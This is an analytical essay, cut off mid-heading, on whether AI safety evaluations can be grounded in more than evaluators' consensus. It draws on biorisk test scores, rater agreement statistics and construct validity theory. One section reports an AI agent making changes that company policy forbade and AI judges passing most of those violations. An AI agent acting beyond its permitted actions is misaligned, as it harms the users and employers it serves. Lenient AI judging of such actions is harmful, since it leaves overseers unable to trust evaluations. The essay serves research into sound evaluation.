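# Whether AI safety evaluations can be grounded in more than evaluators' agreement

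## The claim an evaluation makes and the worry about consensus

An AI safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI system could do or already does. Developers test their own models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards, and outside organisations run further tests. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) write that evaluators usually pick a target, such as a risk of harm, turn it into something they can observe and count, measure it, and judge the result against a baseline such as "safe enough". They call evaluation "never neutral" because people decide what to evaluate, how to measure it and which results count as good.

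A safety evaluation produces a verdict about a model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require. It rated the alignment risk, roughly the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions with catastrophic results, as "low rather than very low". These verdicts seem to describe the model as a blood test result describes a patient. But people wrote the tests, decided which answers were right and chose where "low" risk ends, and others in the field accepted their choices. A sceptic can therefore ask whether "low risk" describes the model at all, or only what evaluators have come to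 accept.

### From answers to a decision

An evaluation turns a model's answers into a score, the score supports a claim about a property of the model, and the claim informs the decision about releasing it. OpenAI's test of biological-risk knowledge in GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, shows all these steps. OpenAI released the model in October 2026 to approved organisations only. The figures come from the company's system card, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

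OpenAI scored the model on its most frequent answer to each question over 32 attempts. The model got 78.3% of the questions right when refusals did not count as correct. Because safety training may hide knowledge that the model has, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 85.0%. The company's indicative threshold for "High" capability is 80%, so the scoring rule determines whether the model is above or below it.

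Evaluators use a test score to learn about a construct, the property the test is meant to measure. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety report on an earlier product, defines the construct behind the High label as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. GPT-Rosalind-6 shows how the score can differ from the construct, because it has the same weights (the numbers that fix how a model works) as the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. Astra refused more of the questions, 29.2% against 9.4%, and scored 63.3%. Whatever the weights contain that could help a novice is presumably in both products, yet their scores differ by fifteen points.

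The developer then decides how to classify the model. GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High threshold on three of four tests when refusals were counted as correct, and OpenAI kept it in the High class. Under its *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI also treated the earlier ChatGPT agent as High, even though it stated that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model may advance to its next stage. The review's determinations may go to an internal advisory group, and a board committee may oversee them.

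An evaluation standard sets what evaluators test, how they score the answers and which scores support which conclusions. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the claim that evaluators make from it about the construct, meaning what the test is supposed to measure. Theorists of testing disagree about what that support consists of. OpenAI raised a question of validity about its tests of GPT-Rosalind-6 when it noted that they measure specific capabilities and do not amount to a full examination of the capacity to cause biological harm. Sometimes the construct itself is unclear. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles introducing benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) and found that many had contested or unclear definitions of what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

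### The request set and the biology test

Two examples show where people have to agree. The first is a request set, a list of things a user might type to a chatbot. Raters label each request harmful or harmless. Evaluators then give the requests to a model and count how often it refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones.

The rater's verdict serves here as the reference label, the answer that evaluators treat as correct when they score a test. Researchers often call this label "ground truth", which suggests a source outside anyone's opinion, even when it comes from agreement among raters. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a collection of sentences from models' written reasoning, eight annotators labelled a first portion "to establish ground truth". They discussed disagreements with the researchers, refined the definitions along the way, and settled the final labels by majority vote.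 In *MetaHarm* (2025), a collection of YouTube videos, ground truth means full or partial agreement among domain experts, crowdworkers and the model GPT-4-Turbo.

Evaluators make some choices before any rater sees a request, such as whether to label the request or the exchange that follows. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of 6,000 requests were labeled malicious, but only 509 of them led even one of seven models to fail. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), annotators were told to score only the reply and to place borderline cases in a middle, "suspicious" band. Someone also has to decide how harmful a request is. The raters for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) put a request for ways to insult someone in the class "Completely Harmful", but another panel might well have put it lower.

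The biology test is a written exam about laboratory work. It should help evaluators estimate uplift, which is the difference an AI system makes to what a person can accomplish, compared with other available tools. ProtocolQA is a good example. Its questions use published laboratory protocols with a step altered or left out. The test-taker is told what went wrong in the experiment and has to find the fix. The version in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has 82 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a harder short-answer version that the company made from 108 questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still lists that version among the biology tests.

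The answer key of this test comes from errors that the question writers deliberately put into published protocols, not from a vote. OpenAI gave its version to 19 scientists with doctorates. Their median score was 42%, and what the company calls the "consensus expert baseline" was 54%. Experts therefore often disagree with the key, and the evaluators treat the key as correct. The evaluators still have to agree that the published protocol was sound before it was altered and that no other fix would work as well. They also have to agree on which wordings of a short answer to accept and whether to compare a model with the 42% or the 54% figure. Most importantly, they have to accept that fixing a protocol on paper is relevant to helping a novice in a laboratory. Specialists disagree about how relevant written tests are to such help. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure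 the risk* rates the Virology Capabilities Test, which targets the unwritten know-how of practical virology, as substantially more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench, the family of tests that includes ProtocolQA.

Agreement and consensus are easy to confuse. Agreement, or reliability, is the degree to which evaluators or repeated tests give the same result. Two raters in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* agreed on 92.57% of 1,050 pairs of request and reply, although one marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. Consensus is a community's acceptance of a standard or verdict, whatever its reasons. Evaluators can accept a standard even when raters often disagree on how to apply it, and they can reject one that produces high agreement if they think it measures the wrong thing.

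### The consensus argument

Critics tend to put the worry informally. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in a newsletter, wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic's marginal risk assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes" (Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). On his account the company gathers data, the numbers go up a little, and the company then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He asked what higher number would have triggered the next one. His complaint is about the last stretch of the route, from score to verdict. A thorough sceptic can extend it to the whole route, and the result is the consensus argument:

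- P1. Judgements that evaluators accept set what counts as a correct score.
- P2. Evaluators can check a standard only against other things that they accept.
- P3. If P1 and P2 are true, then a standard that passes its checks has shown that evaluators accept it, and nothing further.
- Conclusion. Safety evaluations have no grounding beyond acceptance.

The request set supports P1 best, because its labels come from majority votes and joint reviews. Automating the labels does not obviously remove the reliance on agreement, since somebody had to accept the automated judge. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that an automated labeller or a language model acting as judge typically stands in for the true value. Only 38% of the benchmarks explicitly tied their definitions or measures to an established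 framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The biology test fits P1 less well, since evaluators accept its answer key because of something its authors did to the protocol. P1 also depends on whether judges detect a property such as harmfulness or settle it by their judgement, and on how an accepted rule applies to requests that nobody has yet rated.

The benchmarks themselves provide evidence for P2. The standard way to check a new test is to compare it with a validated test of the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this way, so a new benchmark can only be compared with one that may also be invalid. They compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often produced weakly correlated rankings. A weak correlation can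 mean that one test is bad or that the two tests are based on different but equally defensible ideas of the concept, and it is hard to tell which without a precise definition.

The same circularity appears when researchers improve labels. In *Paved with True Intents*, new human labels for an existing set of requests raised a harm-detecting program's F1 score on held-out material from 0.800 to 0.811. The gain is real, but F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, measures how well the program's output matches reference labels. Whether all checking must work this way is an old question. The makers of the first thermometers had no earlier thermometer to check against, and epistemologists have long argued over whether every justification ends in something that people already accept. Both problems bear on P2.

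The argument depends mostly on P3. P1 and P2 are about where standards and checks come from, whereas P3 is about what the result of a check can show, so a reader may accept the first two premises and still reject it. Desai and colleagues chose the benchmarks and the statistics, but not the correlations they found. One finding was awkward for the field because BBQ is often the only bias test that developers report for a new commercial model, yet accuracy on it correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A defender of P3 will answer that evaluators still have to decide what to make of such a correlation, and that this decision is again a matter of acceptance.

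Evaluators sometimes claim more than their checks can support, and P3 has a point here. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts discussed ambiguous cases until they reached consensus. The researchers then measured agreement on a subset where the first votes had split, obtained 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and took this to confirm the "reliability and robustness" of the labelling. Working out how much agreement can prove requires statistics, theories of validity, and an account of when a community's agreement indicates knowledge. The evidence for P3 includes errors that a whole community shares, but P3 must also account for the cases that seem to count most against it, where evaluators plant an answer in advance or wait for an outcome they do not control.

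Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if grounding means evidence that the evaluators can point to, and not everyone who voices the worry means that by it. P3 is about what checks show, so it leaves open whether an evaluation has grounding that no check shows, just as a village with a single thermometer and no way to test it may still own an accurate one.

### Three readings of the worry

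On the origin reading, the worry is that people produce evaluation standards by agreeing on them. This is true of every standard. Yu and colleagues cite temperature as an example of sound measurement because physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, anchor its scale. But someone still had to propose using water, and others had to agree. Looking up how a standard came about is enough to support the origin reading, as the histories of the request set and the biology test show.

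The evidence reading is the stronger claim that agreement is the only evidence anyone has that a standard measures what it should. This implies that there is no outside check, meaning a test of an evaluation whose result the evaluators do not choose once they have designed the test. An account of how raters reached their labels could not establish that, so the origin reading does not entail the evidence reading. One good outside check would refute the evidence reading for the standard concerned. In ProtocolQA, for example, people chose which step to spoil, but a laboratory could carry out the spoiled protocol and see whether it fails.

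On the constitution reading, evaluators' agreement makes an AI system safe, roughly as a society's treating certain pieces of paper as money makes them legal tender. Neither of the weaker readings entails this. Witnesses' agreement may be the only remaining evidence of how many people attended a meeting, but it doesn't determine how many did. The constitution reading needs an argument about what the word "safe" means, and it fits badly with how evaluators behave. Anthropic moved its alignment verdict from "very low" to "low" because disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. If safety were just what evaluators agree on, incidents would give them no reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz talks of vibes, but he adds that most of the time the process "results in good decisions", which makes sense only if a decision can be good or bad by some measure other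 than its acceptance.

On the evidence reading, evaluators may all be wrong and never find out, whereas on the constitution reading they cannot all be wrong. Agreement would then be the best possible evidence, and the sceptic would have nothing to worry about. An argument that shifts between the two readings seems alarming because of the first and inevitable because of the second.

Which reading is plausible also depends on the property being evaluated. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) sorts disagreements between safety raters by cause: operational failure, where a rater labels the request when the task was to label the reply; ambiguity in the policy; and differences in values. An operational failure is a mistake even if every rater makes it. Where values differ, the constitution reading has more appeal, but there may be no agreement for safety to consist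 in. The constitution reading has little appeal for the biology test. If all evaluators accepted that a model could not help a novice grow a pathogen, and a novice then grew one with its help, the evaluators would have been wrong. It is much harder to say what would show that a unanimous panel was wrong about a request for insults.

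## Agreement between evaluators is not accuracy

On the evidence reading of the consensus argument, agreement is the only evidence evaluators have that a standard measures what it should. The strength of this evidence depends on how agreement is related to accuracy, the share of items that a rater labels correctly. Accuracy is defined only if items have correct labels that a rater can miss, but a sceptic who fears that evaluators may all be wrong also assumes that such labels exist.

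### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high simply because one label is very common. Two raters who never read the replies, and who each call 90% of them harmless at random, will still agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

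A is the raters' observed agreement, and C is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. With two labels, C is the product of the shares of items each rater labels "harmful" plus the product of the shares each labels "harmless". Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

The two raters in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* agreed on 92.57% of request-reply pairs. Given how often each chose "harmful", they would agree on 77.9% by chance, so their kappa is about 0.66. *Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* (Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker, 2022) mentions two suggested minimums for chance-corrected agreement, 0.6 in medicine, which the raters meet, and 0.67 in computational linguistics, which they narrowly miss.

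Evaluators have good reason to want some agreement, because a panel's verdicts are a poor answer key if a new panel's verdicts bear no relation to them. Wong and colleagues repeated a study in which crowdworkers had checked the labels of well-known test sets, with five workers voting on each item. They recruited new workers for nine of the sets and compared the new majority verdicts with the old ones. In three sets the two matched no better than chance, so majority voting had not produced stable labels there. The items were unusually hard, because a program had picked them as likely to carry wrong labels, and more qualified raters did better in a small pilot.

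### How perfect agreement can miss most of the harm

High agreement is much less informative. Suppose evaluators give a model the request set and collect 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. Their labelling guideline omits one type of harm, such as help with secretly tracking a partner, and 60 of the harmful replies are of this type. Two raters follow the guideline carefully, and both flag only the other 40. They agree on every reply, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1. Yet they have missed 60% of the harmful replies. Their accuracy is still 94%, because most of the replies are harmless.

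Two other raters, working from a complete guideline, might each label 90% of the harmful replies and 90% of the harmless ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Each would catch 90 of the 100 harmful replies but also wrongly flag 90 harmless ones. They would agree on 82% of the replies, but because each flags 18% of them, chance agreement is about 70.5% and kappa is only 0.39. A team that chose its raters by kappa would therefore keep the other pair, which misses most of the harmful replies.

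Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that high chance-corrected agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. To show that it is not sufficient, they give the extreme case of two raters who always choose the wrong one of two labels and so agree perfectly. They also report a real case that resembles the request set, from a collection of texts that one of the two researchers had helped to build. Annotators marked names in the texts and tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot ones, so their shared misses counted as agreement.

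To show that raters can be accurate without a high kappa, they use a task where 95% of items belong to one category. They calculate that two raters with 90% accuracy would have a kappa of −0.053, but this treats 90% as the rate at which the raters agree with each other. If the raters' errors are independent and equally likely in both categories, they agree on 82% of items and kappa is about 0.25. The conclusion still holds, because 0.25 is far below both suggested minimum values.

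### Recovering accuracy from agreement

With three or more raters, evaluators can sometimes work out how accurate each rater is without any answer key. Suppose rater i labels a reply correctly with probability pᵢ, whether the reply is harmful or harmless. Suppose also that the raters' errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on a reply makes another's neither more nor less likely. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is therefore

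aᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

Multiplying this out gives 1 − pᵢ − pⱼ + 2pᵢpⱼ. If we double it and subtract 1, the result factorises:

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 measures a rater's edge over a coin toss. It is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Three raters give three such equations with three unknowns. To find the first rater's edge, we multiply the two equations that involve this rater and divide by the third, which cancels the other two raters:

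(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

If the three raters' accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first and second raters agree on 74% of replies, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. An evaluator who knows only these three rates can double each one and subtract 1, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and then calculate 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which gives the first rater an accuracy of 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the others. The calculation works because, if errors are independent, the raters' labels are correlated only through the correct label, and more accurate raters agree with the rest more often.

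The Dawid–Skene model is the general form of this idea. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate error rates in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their model allows any number of labels and includes the share of items in each category and a separate set of error rates for each rater and true category. The estimation alternates between using the current error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item and using those probabilities to revise the error rates. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, solve the two-label case more directly, from how the raters' votes vary together. They prove that, under their assumptions, the estimates approach the true values as the number of items grows. *Noisy-Label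 Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene model to check whether a program's stated probabilities are right when the only labels available are unreliable.

The model can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. The first two raters wrongly choose category 1 for 40% and 30% of the items that belong in category 2, while the third correctly labels 80% of those items and 90% of the items in category 1. The two hypotheses then have these relative weights:

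- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Under the model, the item has a 0.89 probability of belonging to category 2, even though most raters chose category 1. This is a problem for P3, the premise that passing a check shows only acceptance, because evaluators who use the model can conclude from their own votes that most of them are wrong about an item. But they can trust that conclusion only if the model's assumptions hold.

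### Two assumptions that the votes do not supply

The equation for the first rater gives the square of the edge, 0.64, so the edge could be 0.8 or −0.8. Three raters with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so these raters agree at the same rates as before: 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. If we swap "harmful" and "harmless" in the list of correct labels and replace every accuracy p by 1 − p, every pattern of votes stays as likely as it was, so collecting more votes does not help us tell the two cases apart.

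Jaffe and colleagues choose between the two solutions by assuming that more than half of the raters do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter write that if too many raters give deliberately wrong answers, the Dawid–Skene model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". The assumption is usually safe for the request set. Raters who were wrong nine times out of ten would probably have mixed up the two labels, and a few test replies whose correct labels are already known would expose them. Knowing that most of the replies are harmless would also settle the choice, because most of them are harmful in the mirror-image solution. But evaluators can't learn from the votes alone that most raters beat chance or that most replies are harmless.

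Independence is harder to defend. Suppose the three raters share a guideline that gives the correct label in 60% of cases. They follow it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their slips are independent of one another and of the guideline's errors. A rater is right when they follow the guideline and it is correct, or when they slip and it is wrong. The first rater's accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the others' accuracies are 0.56 and 0.54.

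Two of these raters agree whenever both follow the guideline or both depart from it, so their agreement rates are once again 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. The method still returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but these figures are how often each rater follows the guideline. It would return the same figures if the guideline were right only half the time and the raters were no more accurate than chance.

| Situation | True accuracies | Agreement rates | Accuracies the method returns |
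|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters, mostly right | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Independent raters, mostly wrong | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |
| Shared guideline, right in 60% of cases | 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 |

A fourth rater makes it possible to detect some kinds of dependence. Four raters have six agreement rates but only four accuracies, so under independence the rates must satisfy further equations, such as

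(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₃₄ − 1) = (2a₁₃ − 1)(2a₂₄ − 1)

If only the first two raters copy from each other, the left side will usually be too large and the evaluators will notice. But if all four follow the same guideline, the equation holds exactly. The evaluators can therefore detect an error that only some of their raters share, but not one that all of them share.

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) extends the Dawid–Skene model to raters who fall into groups, where the members of each group follow something that is itself only an imperfect guide to the truth. The original model is the special case with one group that follows the truth directly. The raters in the guideline example also form one group, but they follow the guideline, and the votes look the same either way. The paper acknowledges that its extended model is generally non-identifiable, meaning that different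 parameter values can fit the same data equally well. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes that raters err independently, as "a simplified version of reality" that has still proved very useful. It is useful when raters err for their own reasons, such as tiredness or carelessness, but it fits poorly when they have all trained on one guideline and discussed the difficult cases until they agreed.

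### Shared errors among AI judges

Language models now do much of the labelling, and their errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and the models tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction.

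Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so models can be expected to share more errors than they would by choosing randomly. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, because two models that answer a question correctly are counted as sharing an error if the key is wrong. But these explanations do not easily explain why models from the same company shared more errors than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, the models' underlying design.

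Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions that it got wrong itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap in mistakes with a statistic that has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. They set that term to the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair, so a value of 0 means that the models agree exactly as often as independence predicts. They needed an answer key to determine those accuracies.

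Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held when the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

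Drawing judges from several companies may not make their errors independent. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models, pairing only models from different developers, and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. They did not show that similarity causes the high marks, because they could not make a model less similar without also changing what it could do. Neither study tested judgements about harm, and newer models are more capable than the ones they used.

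In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested judges on whether an AI agent had broken its employer's rules, a question closer to safety. Im ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, in which the agent could change bookings and orders. The benchmark's scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored answer. The AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the transcript without that answer. When it judged a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Most of the disagreement came from the judge being more lenient, as it passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark marked as failures.

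Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any automated verdict. In 11 of them the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11 in the original set-up, which could not fit some of the transcripts in full. When Im gave the judges complete transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini passed 10, the larger GPT-4.1 passed 9 and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6. The two weaker judges must therefore have passed at least 8 of the same conversations, so a majority vote among the three would also have passed at least 8, and adding judges would have raised confidence in the wrong verdict.

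The best judge made this error less often than the others, but when Im added the policy document to its instructions, it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human raters considered entirely correct, while catching all 11 forbidden changes. A simple rule that only compares whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred also caught all 11. That is unsurprising, because Im counted a conversation among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for. In a broader group of 53 conversations where the agent had wrongly changed data, wrongly failed to change it or made the wrong change, the rule caught 24, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy document caught 34, and the benchmark's own scoring caught 40.

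The human labels in this study also depend on agreement. The raters were Im and a colleague from the same organisation. They initially agreed in 65% of cases on whether the agent had complied with policy. They met to align their criteria and judged again, which raised agreement to 74.2%, but kappa was still only 0.306. Both had become more likely to answer "compliant", so chance agreement had risen too. They settled their remaining disagreements in a second meeting. The result about forbidden changes does not depend on that meeting, because they had independently agreed on 10 of the 11 cases, and GPT-4.1-mini passed all 10.

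### When the minority is right

If the majority shares an error, a few raters may still know better. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to find their answer. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that receives more votes than people predicted.

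Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. The minority who say "no" probably know the capital is Harrisburg and expect most people to get it wrong. Those who say "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them, so the average predicted share of "yes" votes is higher than the actual share. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more popular than people predicted.

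To see why this can work in general, suppose 60% of people would say yes if the true answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. People know both figures but not which answer is true. Anyone who is unsure will predict a share of yes answers between 60% and 90%, depending on how likely they think each answer is. The actual share will be below the average prediction if the true answer is no and above it if the true answer is yes, so in both cases more people give the correct answer than predicted.

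Asking people how confident they are cannot replace asking them to predict the votes. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions. On each, two thirds of people vote yes, the yes voters are 67% confident, and the no voters are 83% confident. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other. A rule that used only votes and confidence would give both questions the same answer, so it would get one wrong.

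The proof assumes that people know how the votes would fall under each possible answer, start from the same background probabilities, and revise them correctly using their own evidence. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer, that there are many voters, and that at least some of them vote for the wrong answer. Real people do not meet these conditions exactly, but the method tolerates some departures. For example, if people who find the prediction too difficult simply guess that the votes will split evenly, the result moves closer to the majority verdict.

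Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions for dermatologists to classify and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for trivia. They could count errors because they had biopsy results for the lesions, market prices for the artworks and known answers to the other questions. They suggest the method also suits questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as disputes about history or artistic merit, but they did not test it on such questions in this study.

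In the request set, the method could help with a request that looks like ordinary chemistry homework but that a few specialists recognise as a step towards a weapon. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters call it harmless and expect 90% of raters to agree, while the other 30 call it harmful and expect 75% of raters to call it harmless. On average, the raters predict that 85.5% will call it harmless. Only 70% do, so the method selects "harmful", whereas a majority vote would select "harmless".

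The method would not have found the 60 harmful replies that the incomplete guideline left out. All the raters followed the guideline, so none of them voted "harmful" for those replies or would have predicted that anyone else would. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits the available evidence may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

Some raters may judge that a request for ways to insult someone is harmful because they mind insults more than the others do, not because they know something the others don't. If the majority underestimates how many raters feel this way, "harmful" will be surprisingly popular. That would show that the majority misjudged other people's attitudes, not that it was wrong about the request.

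## Three accounts of what makes a test valid

An accurate score can still mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. The question writers planted the errors in the biology test, so evaluators can count a model's right answers. But they may still not know whether the model could help a novice in a laboratory. Theorists of testing have three main accounts of what would make the score a valid measure of that ability. One bases validity on the theory surrounding the construct (the ability being tested), another on the argument that leads from the score to a decision, and the third on what causes the scores. The accounts differ on whether a whole community can be wrong about a test, which matters for the consensus argument.

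### A construct's place in a network

Testers can often validate a test by comparing it with a criterion, an independent measure of what they want to predict. An employer, for example, can compare applicants' test scores with their later job performance. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl asked what testers should do when no available criterion is fully adequate. A psychiatrist's rating of a patient's rigidity, for instance, may be no more accurate than the test it is supposed to validate.

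They answered that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a system of laws that link constructs to one another and to things people can observe. The laws may be statistical, but some must involve observations. A tester who claims a test measures the construct adds this claim to the network, derives predictions about the scores and collects data. The claim gains support when the predictions come true, especially if the predictions concern very different things.

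Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test may measure academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. In their example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The near-zero correlations make ambition an unlikely explanation, and the others fit a theory of anxiety.

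For the biology test, evaluators might predict that experienced laboratory workers will outscore people with no laboratory experience, and that a model's score will depend little on its skill at exams in unrelated subjects. They might also predict that novices will get further with a high-scoring model than with a low-scoring one. This prediction matters most, and testing it would require a laboratory trial.

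Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to estimate how valid a test is rather than declare it valid or invalid. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%, and the true share would lie between 36% and 84%. Such an estimate is harder to make for the biology test, because evaluators would have to know what the construct excludes. For example, it is unclear whether it excludes skill at reading technical text, which raises a model's score but may also make the model more useful to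 a novice.

On the network account, a whole community is wrong about a test if the network they accept makes predictions that would fail, even if nobody has checked those predictions yet. People can also come to trust a test over the judgements that first gave them reason to use it. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that psychologists would not conclude the test had failed if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid. A separate problem is how a first standard can earn such authority when there is nothing better to check it against.

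When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been poor, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Researchers can change the network, but doing so redefines the construct. For example, if novices gained nothing from high-scoring models, evaluators could decide that by "helping a novice" they had only ever meant giving correct written advice. Cronbach and Meehl require researchers to test the changed network on new data, which makes this kind of redefinition harder but doesn't rule it out.

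They also admit that researchers cannot validate a test publicly unless its users accept much the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and another includes suppressed hostility, the evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not. The need for a shared network supports P2, the premise that evaluators can check a standard only against other things they accept. But evaluators who accept the same network still cannot choose whether its predictions come true.

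The more serious worry is that a network may be coherent but describe the wrong ability. Suppose a dozen biology tests all reward recall of published papers. Their scores will correlate strongly with one another and will probably all rise as models get larger. If evaluators predicted only these two results, their predictions will hold even if recall is of little use to a novice. Cronbach and Meehl guard against this by asking for many kinds of predictions, including some about what should not correlate. Evaluators can't make many kinds of predictions if their network contains only written tests.

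### An argument from a score to a use

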